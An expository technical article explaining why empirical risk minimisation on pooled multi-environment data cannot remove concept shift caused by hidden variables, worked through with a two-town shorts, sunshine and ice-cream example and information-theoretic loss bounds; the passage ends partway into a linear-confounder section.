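# Why training on pooled, diverse data cannot remove concept shift caused by hidden variables

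## What pooled training learns, and how data can differ between settings

A predictive model is a rule that takes an input X, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and predicts an outcome Y, such as whether the patient will have a heart attack. Developers fit the rule to past examples, which they often pool from many hospitals, countries or years because they expect the variety to make the rule hold in places that supplied no data. This works for some differences between places, but it fails under concept shift, where the same input goes with different odds of the outcome in different places. A common source of concept shift is a hidden variable, a cause of the outcome that nobody recorded among the inputs and that is more common in some places than in others.

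### Environments, loss and empirical risk minimisation

An environment, written E, is a setting with its own probability distribution over inputs and outcomes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a particular hospital, time or study, or some intersection of these. An environment label records which environment an example came from.

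A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, given what happened. For a yes-or-no outcome Y (1 or 0) and a predicted probability f that Y = 1, the log loss is −log f if Y = 1 and −log(1 − f) if Y = 0, so a confident mistake gives a large loss. For a numerical outcome, the usual choice is the squared error, (Y − f)², where f is the predicted value.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a set of candidate rules, the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. Developers want a low expected loss over the whole distribution, but they don't know that distribution, so they use the sample average as an estimate. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) justifies this with the law of large numbers, by which the average over many independent draws approaches the expectation. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, counts least squares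 and maximum likelihood among the special cases of ERM. He assumes that P(X) and P(Y given X) are unknown but fixed. With several environments there is no single fixed distribution, unless the mixture counts as one. ERM in effect treats the mixture as one, because it minimises the total loss over every example from every environment, as Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Shift Happens*.

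### What ERM converges to

Suppose the data are unlimited and the model is flexible enough to represent any function of X. ERM can then pick its prediction separately for each input value x, and it is enough to look at one of them. Let q be the share of training examples with X = x in which the outcome occurred. The expected log loss of predicting f is

−q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f)

Its slope in f is −q/f + (1 − q)/(1 − f), which is negative below f = q, zero at f = q and positive above it. The best prediction is therefore q itself, the probability of the outcome given the input. For squared error, let m be the mean of Y among examples with X = x. Then

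E[(Y − f)² given X = x] = Var(Y given X = x) + (m − f)²

The prediction doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero when f = m. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) gives both limits as standard facts. They don't depend on how the model works inside, so a neural network and a giant lookup table approach the same predictions if both are flexible enough.

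This limit is the pooled predictor, and the probabilities in it belong to the training mixture. For a yes-or-no outcome it splits up as follows:

P(Y given X = x) = sum over e of P(E = e given X = x) × P(Y given X = x, E = e)

At an input x, the pooled predictor is a weighted average of the rules that are correct in each environment. Each environment's weight is the share of examples with input x that came from it, which depends on how much data it supplied and how often x occurs there. If the local rules agree at x, the pooled predictor matches them. Otherwise its prediction lies between theirs, and adding more data in the same proportions only makes the estimate of that average more precise.

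### Covariate, label and concept shift

Environments can differ in several ways, which have standard names based on which probability changes. The covariate and concept shift examples below are from the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, and the label shift example is from Butler and colleagues.

| Shift | What differs | What stays the same | Example |
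|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A model that tells cats from dogs trains on photographs and then meets cartoons |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | A disease is more common at one hospital, but its symptoms are identical |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Nothing in particular | Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink |

Butler and colleagues use "concept shift" only for cases in which P(X) stays constant, while Reddy and colleagues use it for any difference in P(Y given X). The wider sense is the relevant one here because pooled training goes wrong when P(Y given X) differs, whether or not P(X) also differs.

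Label shift usually causes concept shift in the wider sense. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. At the first hospital, 1% of patients have the disease, so a patient with the symptom has about a 7% chance of having it. At the second, 10% have the disease, so the chance is about 47%. A model trained on equal numbers of patients from both will learn a probability of about 32%, which is closer to 47% than to 7% because the second hospital supplies most of the patients with the symptom.

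Real differences tend to be mixtures, and there is an exact way to divide them. Federici, Tomioka and Forré, in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, use mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. With E marking which of two distributions an example came from, their identity reads

I(X, Y; E) = I(X; E) + I(Y; E given X)

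The left side measures the total shift. The first term on the right is how much information the inputs alone give about the environment, and the second is how much the outcome adds once the input is known. The second term is the concept shift, and it is zero exactly when P(Y given X) is the same in both environments.

The comparison only makes sense for inputs that occur in both environments. Where the inputs don't overlap, the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a replacement measure. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) avoid the problem by comparing losses only over a "shared distribution", which puts most weight on inputs that are common in both environments.

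### Why varied data helps under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, every environment has the same P(Y given X). The weights in the formula for the pooled predictor sum to one, so they drop out, and the pooled predictor is correct in every environment, however lopsided the mixture. A trained model can still go wrong where the training data contain no examples near x, because the data don't determine the prediction there. Federici and colleagues note that the model's behaviour at such inputs can't be guaranteed without further assumptions. Trust in diverse data is justified in this case, because a new source with different inputs fills such a gap, and what the model learns from it is valid in all the other environments too.

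Cai and colleagues give a practical example. A model trained in West Virginia to predict employment from demographic data is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. If accuracy drops because some demographic groups are rare in West Virginia, the remedy is to survey those groups in Maryland and retrain the model.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, also prove a theorem about plain maximum likelihood, which is ERM with log loss, trained on data from the source environment alone. If the model class contains the true P(Y given X), then under mild conditions the excess loss in the target (the loss above that of the best predictor for that environment) shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. No other method does better by more than a constant factor. The multiplier on 1/n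 is large when predicting well in the target depends on features that barely vary in the source, and a more varied source would help in that case. The guarantee does not hold if the model class is too simple to contain the true P(Y given X). The model then cannot be accurate for every input, and the mix of inputs in the training data affects where it is accurate.

Experiments mostly support this. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained driving models in a simulator and varied the scene, season, weather, time of day and surrounding traffic. Training under several kinds of conditions instead of one raised success on unfamiliar urban scenes from 60.6% to 70.1% and slightly reduced it under the home conditions. The shift between driving conditions is plausibly close to covariate shift, since the same view of the road requires much the same steering in any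 setting.

Broader training data doesn't always reduce error, though. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models on inferring a linear function from examples. When training inputs and coefficients ranged from −1 to 1, the mean squared error was 27.06 at the largest test scale, which was ten times the smallest. Widening the training range to between −5 and 5 cut that error to 1.61, but raised the error at the smallest scale from 0.000009 to 0.01. Widening it to between −100 and 100 produced large errors even inside the training range. That change also made the target values far larger and more variable, so the result is weak evidence against broad coverage itself.

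### When a hidden variable produces concept shift

A hidden variable, Z, is a cause of Y that is absent from the model's inputs. A confounder causes both X and Y. For example, hot weather makes people put on shorts and buy ice cream. A confounder may be recorded or hidden. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a social services programme (X) and children's cognitive ability (Y), where a family's socioeconomic status (Z) influences both.

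Suppose that the process which turns X and Z into Y is the same everywhere, so that P(Y given X, Z) does not depend on the environment. What a model without access to Z can learn in environment e is then an average over the values of Z:

P(Y given X = x, E = e) = sum over z of P(Y given X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z given X = x, E = e)

The environment enters only through the last factor. If Z has two values, 0 and 1, subtracting this expression for environment b from the one for environment a gives the gap between the two correct predictions of Y = 1:

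[P(Y = 1 given x, Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 given x, Z = 0)] × [P(Z = 1 given x, E = a) − P(Z = 1 given x, E = b)]

Because this is a product, concept shift at x requires both brackets to be nonzero, so Y must depend on Z once X is known, and P(Z given X) must differ between the environments. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026) derive the same structure for medical trials in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*. When the mean outcome is linear in Z, the gap equals Z's effect times the difference in Z's average among people with the same X. If Z has many values, both conditions are still necessary, but the differences for separate values could cancel out by coincidence, leaving no concept shift.

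The second condition concerns P(Z given X), which can stay the same even when P(Z) changes. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity. The model is trained on the general population and then used at a rehabilitation centre for recent smokers. Smoking is the unrecorded variable Z, and P(Z given X) is very different at the centre, so the model's probabilities are wrong there. If the inputs included a blood test that settled whether someone smokes, P(Z given X) would be 0 or 1 in both places, and the centre would pose only a covariate shift, however many smokers it had. The argument against pooled data therefore assumes that the inputs leave real doubt about Z.

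Z need not cause X. In a randomised trial, chance assigns the treatment, so no hidden trait can influence who receives it. Asiaee and colleagues point out that the treatment's average effect can still differ in the population outside the trial, if people there differ in some unrecorded trait that changes how well the treatment works. Z can even be independent of X, so that P(Z given X) equals P(Z). The inputs can then have the same distribution in every environment, in which case the shift cannot be detected from them. More data from the old environments doesn't help either. An appendix to *Prognostic Adjustment with Efficient Estimators to Unbiasedly Leverage Historical Data* (2023) points out that even a perfectly learned model of historical patients will not match the patients in a new trial if an unobserved variable has shifted between the two groups.

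Reddy and colleagues describe how the kind of shift depends on where Z acts. If Z affects Y only through X, a change in Z produces covariate shift, and pooling is safe. If Z affects X only through Y, the result is label shift. If Z affects both directly, P(X), P(Y) and P(Y given X) can all change together.

Some concept shifts have a more direct cause. Butler and colleagues mention the revised clinical criteria for sepsis, which changed which patients count as having it. One could also call the criteria in force a hidden variable, but the natural remedy is to relabel the old records.

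### With and without data from the target

How much anyone can do about a shift depends on what data they have from the setting where the model will run. In domain generalisation they have none, so the model trains on several other environments. In domain adaptation they have some, and *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) follows the common convention that these data are inputs without outcomes. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026) applies the distinction to oil and gas drilling, where each well is an environment. Engineers may have no measurements from a new well, sensor readings alone, or readings plus a few measured outcomes.

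Inputs alone are enough to correct for covariate shift, provided the training data cover the target's inputs. The standard method, described in Dive into Deep Learning, weights each training example by the probability of its input in the target divided by that input's probability in the training data. This method cannot correct for a hidden variable that is unrelated to X, because the inputs have the same distribution in every setting and all the weights equal one. For a large change in P(Y given X), Cai and colleagues suggest collecting labelled examples in the target, or finding additional inputs that make the relationship between X and Y stable again.

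By definition, domain generalisation provides no labelled examples from the target, so a learner has to use the differences between training environments to find what is stable. Those differences may not be enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if a misleading pattern holds in every training environment, nothing in the data shows that it will fail elsewhere.

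## The calculation with one hidden variable

The machine learning researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued in 2022 that collecting training data from every place, including those where the model will later run, does not remove concept shift between places when a cause of the outcome is hidden. They were addressing the hope that very large models trained by ERM on very varied data would work anywhere, but the argument requires only three yes-or-no variables. X = 1 means that a person is wearing shorts, Y = 1 that the person buys an ice cream, and Z = 1 that the sun is out. The model's data include clothes and purchases but not the weather.

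### The remark behind the argument

Kirk and Krueger adapted the argument from a remark in an earlier paper. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proposes training a model to have similar losses in all its training environments. It proves a theorem about an idealised case, in which there is an environment for every possible intervention on the inputs. An intervention forces a variable to take some value, regardless of its usual causes. The theorem assumes that the inputs include every cause of Y, that Y is equally unpredictable at every input, and that no intervention changes the mechanism, the process by which the causes produce Y. Under these assumptions, the mechanism is the rule with the lowest loss among all rules whose losses are exactly equal across these environments.

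In Remark 1, right after the theorem, Krueger and colleagues point out that ERM does not in general recover the mechanism, even with data from all of these environments. The rule it learns depends on how much of the data comes from each. They add that even if the data includes the test environment, a developer doesn't know which environment that is, and so can't simply train on that one.

Their example is Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The labels contain deliberate errors, so a digit's shape matches its label only 75% of the time. In the two training environments, a green digit has an 80% or 90% chance of being labelled "high". In the test environment, the chance is 10%. If nearly all the data come from the training environments, ERM learns to use colour, just as it would with no data from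 the test environment.

Enough data from the third environment would change this. In an equal mixture of the first two, 85% of green digits carry the label "high". If a share w of all the data comes from the third environment, the figure becomes 0.85 − 0.75w. It reaches 0.5, where colour is uninformative, when w is about 47%. Below that share, ERM learns that green suggests a high digit, and above it ERM learns the opposite.

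Krueger and colleagues also work through a smaller case in an appendix to the preprint, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). X can be 0, 1 or 2, and three environments supply equal amounts of data. In the first and third, let u be the probability of seeing X = 2 with Y = 0, and v the probability of seeing X = 2 with Y = 1. In the second environment, an amount of probability k moves from the former to the latter. For the input X = 2, ERM then learns

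P(Y = 1 given X = 2) = (3v + k) / (3u + 3v)

With u = 0.1, v = 0.2 and k = 0.06, the correct answer is 0.667 in two environments and 0.867 in the third. ERM learns 0.733, which is wrong in all three.

In the remark, the inputs include every cause of Y, so a stable rule exists that uses only the inputs, although ERM fails to find it. Kirk and Krueger changed this one condition by hiding a cause, Z. This makes the problem harder because the mechanism depends on both X and Z, so no function of X alone can reproduce it.

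### From the mechanism to a prediction

With the same mechanism everywhere, the correct prediction for people in shorts is the average of their purchase rates in and out of the sun, and only the weights depend on the environment. The weight on the sunny rate is P(Z = 1 given X = 1, E = e). To find it, let s be the share of the time that the sun is out in environment e, and suppose that people everywhere dress for the weather in the same way. Bayes' rule then gives

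P(Z = 1 given X = 1, E = e) = P(X = 1 given Z = 1) × s / [P(X = 1 given Z = 1) × s + P(X = 1 given Z = 0) × (1 − s)]

In a sunnier place, a person in shorts is more likely to be in the sun, and so more likely to buy an ice cream.

In Kirk and Krueger's example, a person in shorts buys ice cream with probability 0.9 when it is sunny and 0.25 when it isn't. The correct prediction for a person in shorts is 0.25 + 0.65 × P(Z = 1 given X = 1, E = e), which can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.9. They concluded that no single value is reliable in every climate, and that a model trained by ERM will predict well in a new location only if it is as sunny there as in the average training location.

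Kirk and Krueger's formula mistakenly weights the two kinds of weather by P(Z) instead of P(Z given X). The two are equal only if clothes don't depend on the weather, but in this example they do. Suppose 80% of people wear shorts in the sun and 20% wear them otherwise. In a town that is sunny 80% of the time, about 94% of the people in shorts are in the sun, so the correct prediction is 0.862, whereas their formula gives 0.77. For a town that is sunny 10% of the time, the correct prediction is 0.45 and their formula gives 0.315.

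The conclusion still holds after the correction, because P(Z given X) still depends on the climate. The exception is a world in which people wear shorts only in the sun, where the correct prediction would be 0.9 in every town.

### Two towns

The numbers in this example are not Kirk and Krueger's. People buy ice cream with a probability of 0.9 when it is sunny and 0.1 when it is not, whatever they are wearing, so shorts have no effect on whether they buy it. As before, 80% of people wear shorts when it is sunny and 20% when it is not. It is sunny 80% of the time in town A and 10% of the time in town B. With 1,000 observations from each town, the expected counts are as follows.

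| | Town A | Town B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| In shorts, sunny | 640 | 80 | 720 |
| In shorts, not sunny | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| All in shorts | 680 | 260 | 940 |
| Of these, buy ice cream | 580 | 90 | 670 |
| **Share who buy, in shorts** | **0.853** | **0.346** | **0.713** |
| All not in shorts | 320 | 740 | 1,060 |
| Of these, buy ice cream | 160 | 90 | 250 |
| **Share who buy, not in shorts** | **0.5** | **0.122** | **0.236** |

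For example, the 580 buyers in shorts in town A are 90% of the 640 people in shorts who are in the sun plus 10% of the 40 who aren't. The shares in the first two columns are the best possible predictions in each town for a model that knows only what a person is wearing. The last column shows what ERM learns from the pooled data.

The pooled prediction for people in shorts, 0.713, is too low in town A and far too high in town B. If the model has to answer yes or no, it will answer "yes" for everyone in shorts in B, even though "no" is right for 170 of those 260 people. This happens even though B supplied half of the training data.

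A routine test would not expose the problem. Developers usually test the model on a random part of their data that they set aside. In a random part of this pool, 71.3% of the people in shorts buy ice cream, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Developers can see the error only if they check the two towns separately, which requires a record of which town each observation came from.

### More data and more towns

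Collecting more observations from both towns doesn't move the learned value toward 0.346, because the value converges to 0.713. With 1,000 observations of people in shorts, it will typically be within about 0.014 of 0.713, and with a million, within about 0.0005.

The pooled data are indistinguishable from data collected in a single town that is sunny 45% of the time, the average of 80% and 10%. In the same weather, people in A and B dress and buy in the same way, so only the overall share of sunny observations matters. The pooled predictor is exactly right for that single town but wrong for both A and B. This is the correct version of Kirk and Krueger's point about the average training location.

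The average depends on the mix of towns in the dataset. With nine towns like A and one like B, and the same number of observations from each, the average share of sun is 73% and the prediction for people in shorts rises to 0.832. The model is now worse for B, even though the dataset covers ten towns instead of two.

Giving more weight to town B only moves the error from B to A. "Yes" is the better answer for people in shorts wherever it is sunny more than 20% of the time, because most people in shorts there are in the sun. The average across the pooled data would fall below 20% only if B supplied more than six sevenths of the data. The model would then answer "no" for people in shorts in both towns, which is wrong in A.

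More varied climates don't help either. Suppose a developer collects equal amounts of data from a hundred towns, with shares of sun spread evenly between 0% and 90%. The average is again 45%, and the model again learns 0.713. The correct predictions in these towns range from 0.1 to 0.878, so the model is even further off in some of them than it is in B. Under covariate shift, a new town would have supplied inputs missing from the data, but here both values of X were already common in the first two towns.

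### Labels repair prediction, but not causal understanding

Kirk and Krueger also concluded that, without environment labels, ERM can never learn a model free of causal confusion. A causally confused model misrepresents what causes what, for example by treating shorts as a cause of ice cream purchases. This claim is separate from the one about prediction, and environment labels help only with prediction.

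Suppose the developer adds the town's name to the inputs. ERM can now learn a separate value for each town, and with enough data it will reach 0.853 in A and 0.346 in B, which are the best possible predictions from clothes and town. This only works for towns in the training data. In a new town that is sunny 30% of the time, the correct prediction for people in shorts is 0.605, so neither learned value would be right.

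Now suppose that the council in town A wants to help its ice cream sellers and pays everyone to wear shorts. The payment doesn't change the weather, so the sun is still out 80% of the time, and the share of people who buy ice cream is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

This is the same share as before the campaign. A council that relied on the model's correct prediction of 0.853 for people in shorts would wrongly expect sales to rise. Shorts are evidence of sun when people choose their own clothes, but not when the council pays for them. The probability of Y in the second case is usually written P(Y given do(X = 1)), where "do" marks an intervention. In town A it is 0.74, while P(Y given X = 1) is 0.853.

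Krueger and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, where they say their goal is OOD generalisation, not causal inference. A non-causal relationship can still be stable enough for good predictions, but choosing an intervention requires a causal model.

The slip in Kirk and Krueger's formula is that it averages over the weather with the weights P(Z) instead of P(Z given X). The weights P(Z) give the correct answer to the council's question, provided that weather is the only confounder, while P(Z given X) gives the correct prediction for someone who chose to wear shorts. Their formula therefore describes an intervention, although their argument at that point is about prediction.

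Knowing the causal structure would not produce one accurate prediction for all towns. If everyone wore shorts, 74% of people would buy ice cream in A and 18% in B. But the effect of shorts is zero in both towns. Kirk and Krueger suggest that the real effect is probably weak, and perhaps negative, since someone in shorts is already cooler. They accept that a model built on this effect might predict purchases poorly, but it would correctly show that handing out shorts doesn't sell ice cream.

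Either failure can occur without the other. The table compares the two-town example with three variations, using predictions for town A. The last column shows the difference the model learns between people who are wearing shorts and people who aren't. The true effect of shorts is zero, so any other value in that column is wrong as an estimate of that effect.

| Case | Correct prediction for people in shorts | Learned prediction | Learned difference |
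|---|---|---|---|
| Towns A and B, pooled | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.477 |
| The same, with town labels | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.353 |
| Both towns sunny 80% of the time | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.353 |
| Different climates, but people choose shorts by tossing a coin | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0 |

If both towns have the same climate, there is no concept shift and the pooled model predicts as well as possible, but the difference it learns misleads about causes. If people instead choose their clothes by coin toss, the learned difference is correct, but the predictions are wrong in both towns because the towns' climates differ.

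Pooling also exaggerates the apparent effect of shorts. The learned difference between the two groups is 0.477, while the real difference is 0.353 in A and 0.224 in B. Within each town, shorts and ice cream go together because both follow the daily weather. In the pooled data, they also go together because most people in shorts come from A, where it is usually sunny. Town labels remove the association caused by differences between the towns, but not the one caused by daily weather.

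Kirk and Krueger gave another reason to expect causal confusion. A hidden cause makes a perfect fit to the training data impossible, which removes the basis for some people's hope that a model with an almost perfect fit will have found the true causes. In the two-town example, even a model given the weather would fail to predict one purchase in ten. The hope is doubtful anyway, because a model can fit the data perfectly without using causes. If the inputs included the ice cream receipt, a model could predict every purchase from it, although receipts don't cause purchases.

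The word "never" is accurate for the two-town example, where the data contain only clothes and purchases, but it is too strong for training on fixed data in general. Other datasets include records of people's experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that a model can learn general strategies for finding causes from such data without experimenting during training, at least if the data include examples of an expert intervening.

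### What the example assumes

Some of the assumptions only keep the arithmetic simple: the model is flexible, the data are unlimited, and the loss is log loss or squared error. A less flexible model or a finite dataset would add further errors.

The example also assumes that people in both towns dress for the weather in the same way. If they didn't, the pooled data would no longer match data from a single town with average weather, but the concept shift would almost always remain. People in A are four times as likely to wear shorts when it is sunny as when it isn't. If their habits stayed the same, people in B would have to be 144 times as likely to do so for the correct predictions for people in shorts to be the same in both towns.

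It matters more that the weather has the same effect on purchases in both towns, because this means the weather fully explains the shift. If the model knew the weather, the correct predictions would be 0.9 in the sun and 0.1 otherwise, in A, B and any new town where the same mechanism held. If people in B also liked ice cream less, recording the weather would remove only part of the difference between the towns.

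The example also meets both conditions for a hidden variable to produce concept shift. People in shorts are nine times as likely to buy ice cream in the sun as out of it, and the share of them who are in the sun is 94% in town A but only 31% in town B.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the inputs contain no other clue to the town or the weather. The model in the example receives one fact about one person at a time. If the records were grouped by day, the clothes other people wore that day would reveal much about the weather. With richer inputs, such as photographs or text, a large network might infer the hidden variable.

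Even a modest clue changes the result. Suppose that each record also includes the person's accent, which matches the town 90% of the time and is otherwise unrelated to clothes, weather and purchases. The pooled data then contain 302 people in shorts with a B accent, 68 from A and 234 from B, and 139 of them buy ice cream. The model therefore predicts 0.460 for this group, which means "no", the right answer for B. If the accent matched the town 99% of the time, the prediction would be 0.359, close to the correct 0.346. ERM makes this correction without any environment labels because the accent helps to predict purchases. The correction fails for the minority with a misleading accent. With the 90% clue, the model predicts 0.832 for a person in shorts in B who has an A accent, which is worse than the 0.713 it would predict without any clue.

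## How large the unavoidable error is

The pooled predictor is wrong in both towns, but no other single rule does better on average over the training mixture. The remaining error has an exact formula for both log loss and squared error.

### The floor under log loss

Let f(y given x) be the probability that a rule assigns to outcome y at input x. The rule's excess loss on an example from environment e is log P(y given x, e) − log f(y given x). Averaged over all examples, with each environment counted by its share of the data, this is

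average excess loss = E[log (P(Y given X, E) / f(Y given X))]

Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by the pooled probability P(Y given X) splits the average in two:

E[log (P(Y given X, E) / P(Y given X))] + E[log (P(Y given X) / f(Y given X))]

The part that involves E does not depend on the rule f. It is, by definition, I(Y; E given X), the information that the environment provides about the outcome once the input is known. The other part is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far f is from the pooled predictor. It cannot be negative, because −log t ≥ 1 − t for every positive t. This makes the divergence at least 1 minus the average of f(Y given X) / P(Y given X), and that average is at most 1. The divergence is zero only when f is the pooled predictor, so the smallest average excess loss is I(Y; E given X).

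*Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2026) uses this identity for any number of environments, and Federici and colleagues derive it for two. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) states the resulting lower bound but applies it to the total loss, which requires that the input and the environment together determine the outcome. The bound on excess loss doesn't need that condition, which the ice cream example doesn't meet.

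Losses here use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. In the two-town example, the pooled predictor's excess loss is 0.090 nats per person in town A and 0.106 in town B, so the floor is about 0.098. Using the best rule for each town gives an average loss of 0.474 nats, so using one rule for both raises the loss by about a fifth.

More data and larger models can shrink only the KL divergence, because I(Y; E given X) doesn't depend on the number of examples or parameters. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) proves a similar result about accuracy. Under certain conditions, a classifier that ignores a person's group faces a trade-off between groups that neither more samples nor a different class of models can remove. But according to the same paper, separate classifiers can do worse when data are scarce, because the one for the smaller group may overfit. A developer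 with few examples from town B might reasonably accept the unavoidable error of a pooled model to get a more stable estimate.

### What makes the floor high or low

The hidden variable limits the floor. If Y depends on the environment only through X and Z, then the environment can't reveal more about Y than it reveals about Z:

I(Y; E given X) ≤ I(Z; E given X)

In the two-town example, the right-hand side is 0.184 nats. The floor is about half of that because the weather does not fully determine who buys ice cream. If the inputs determine Z, the right-hand side is zero and so is the floor. The floor is also zero if the inputs determine the environment, since E then adds no information beyond X.

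Bondaschi and Gastpar study a predictor that receives n sequences of yes-or-no outcomes from an unknown source and must predict another sequence from the same source. The n sequences act as the input X, and the source is the environment. As n grows, the input identifies the source more precisely, and the excess loss, which is about 1/(2n) nats for most sources, approaches zero. Pooling data from a million people in two towns has no such effect, because the model still receives only one person's clothes when it makes a prediction.

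Adding an input can also raise the floor. Federici and colleagues describe a process with two inputs in which the concept shift is zero if the model uses only the first, positive if it uses both, and at least as large as with both if it uses only the second. The pooled predictor's total loss never rises when it is given another input, but the floor rises when that input improves the best rule for each environment more than it improves the pooled predictor.

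Federici and colleagues also prove a bound for a model trained in one environment and tested in another. Its excess losses in the two environments must add up to at least I(Y; E given X) / (1 − α), where α is the smaller environment's share of the mixture. With equal shares, the bound for the two towns is 0.195, so a model that fits town A perfectly must have an excess loss of at least 0.195 in town B. Its actual excess loss there is 0.41, and a model that fits B perfectly has an excess loss of 0.51 in A. Pooling the data cuts the worse town's excess loss to 0.106, a large improvement over training in a single town.

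### The floor under squared error

Let m(x, e) be the mean of Y at input x in environment e. The excess loss of a prediction f(x) there is its squared distance from this local mean, (m(x, e) − f(x))². The pooled predictor, which averages the local means, has the smallest average excess loss, and what remains is the variance of those means:

smallest average excess loss = E[Var(m(X, E) given X)]

For two environments a and b, this has a simple form at each input. If a share π of the examples with input x comes from environment a, the floor at x is

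π(1 − π) × (m(x, a) − m(x, b))²

With a yes-or-no hidden variable, the difference between the means is Z's effect on the outcome times the difference in P(Z = 1 given x), so the floor grows with the square of each. A hidden cause with half the effect produces a quarter of the excess loss. For people in shorts, the weather changes the chance of a purchase by 0.8, and the share of them in the sun differs by 0.633 between the towns. With π = 0.723, the floor for this group is 0.051. For people not in shorts it is 0.030, and the average over everyone is 0.040. The square root of 0.040 is 0.2, so the pooled prediction is typically off by about 20 percentage points.

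If the spread of Y changes but its mean does not, I(Y; E given X) is positive while the squared-error floor is zero. This is because I(Y; E given X) reflects any change in the distribution of Y, whereas the squared-error floor reflects only changes in the mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the two floors are zero in the same cases.

### "Works everywhere" as a worst-case question

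An average can hide a very bad result in one town. A rule works everywhere if its excess loss is below some tolerance in every environment, so what matters is how small one rule can make its largest excess loss. Bondaschi and Gastpar prove that the answer is the largest value that I(Y; E given X) takes over all possible weightings of the environments:

smallest worst-case excess loss = maximum over weightings of I(Y; E given X)

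No rule can keep its largest excess loss below the maximum of I(Y; E given X) over all weightings of the environments. For any weighting, the largest excess loss is at least the weighted average, which is at least I(Y; E given X) for that weighting. To show that some rule achieves this maximum, Bondaschi and Gastpar (2025), in *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction*, take the weighting with the largest information and its pooled predictor. If this predictor's excess loss in some environment were above the maximum, moving a little weight to that environment would increase the information, which is impossible because it was already at its largest. The argument also implies that the excess loss is the same in every environment with positive weight.

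The theorem extends a classical result for problems without inputs. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) describes that result in terms of a communication channel, in which the source's identity is the message and the outcomes are the signal. The worst-case excess loss equals the channel's capacity, which is the most information it can carry. So a single rule does badly exactly when outcomes would be good evidence of their source.

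For people in shorts, the calculation is short. Let a = 0.853 and b = 0.346 be the correct predictions in towns A and B, and let H(a) and H(b) be the expected log losses of those predictions, 0.418 and 0.645. Setting the excess losses of a compromise f equal in both towns gives

log (f / (1 − f)) = (H(b) − H(a)) / (a − b) ≈ 0.45

so f is about 0.61, and the excess loss is about 0.14 nats in each town. The pooled prediction of 0.713 has an excess loss of 0.055 in A and 0.288 in B. The compromise helps B at A's expense, and any further change that lowers the loss in one town raises it in the other.

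The same thing happens when the rule must also cover people who aren't in shorts. The table shows what ERM learns from different mixtures of data from the two towns, with excess losses in nats per person.

| Share of data from B | Prediction for people in shorts | Excess loss in A | Excess loss in B | Average for this mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.832 | 0.005 | 0.313 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.713 | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.098 |
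| 52% | 0.703 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 90% | 0.460 | 0.346 | 0.008 | 0.042 |

Reweighting helps the worse-off town if the data are lopsided. If B supplied 10% of the examples, a developer who knew which examples those were could weight them more heavily and cut B's excess loss from 0.313 to 0.098. With one rule for both towns, any further cut would make A the worse-off town. The last column also shows why a low average is poor evidence that a model works everywhere. The average is lowest for the mixture with 10% from B, where the model is nearly perfect in A but performs badly in B.

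Adding towns can't lower the worst-case excess loss, because the rule must still cover the old ones. If every new town's climate lies between those of A and B, the worst case doesn't change. A fixed rule's excess loss is a convex function of a town's share of sun, so it is largest at one end of the range. Towns with more extreme climates raise the worst case. With a hundred towns whose shares of sun run from 0% to 90%, the smallest worst-case excess loss is about 0.19 nats, roughly twice the figure for the original pair, and it depends only on the cloudiest and sunniest towns.

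### A linear model with a hidden confounder

Many outcomes are numbers, and many models have several inputs. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, analyse concept shift in a linear model of this kind. In the notation used here, with X as a list of d numbers, their structural equations are

Y = β·X + γ·Z + U

X = ΘV + ΔZ + W

The coefficients β give the direct effect of the inputs on the outcome, and γ gives the direct effect of the hidden variable Z, which may have several components. V is another unrecorded source of variation in the inputs. The matrices Θ and Δ describe how V and Z enter the inputs. U and W are noise, and each component of W has variance τ². The variables V, Z, U and W are independent of one another, and V, U and W have mean zero. Only the distribution of Z differs between environments. Z is a confounder because it appears in both equations.

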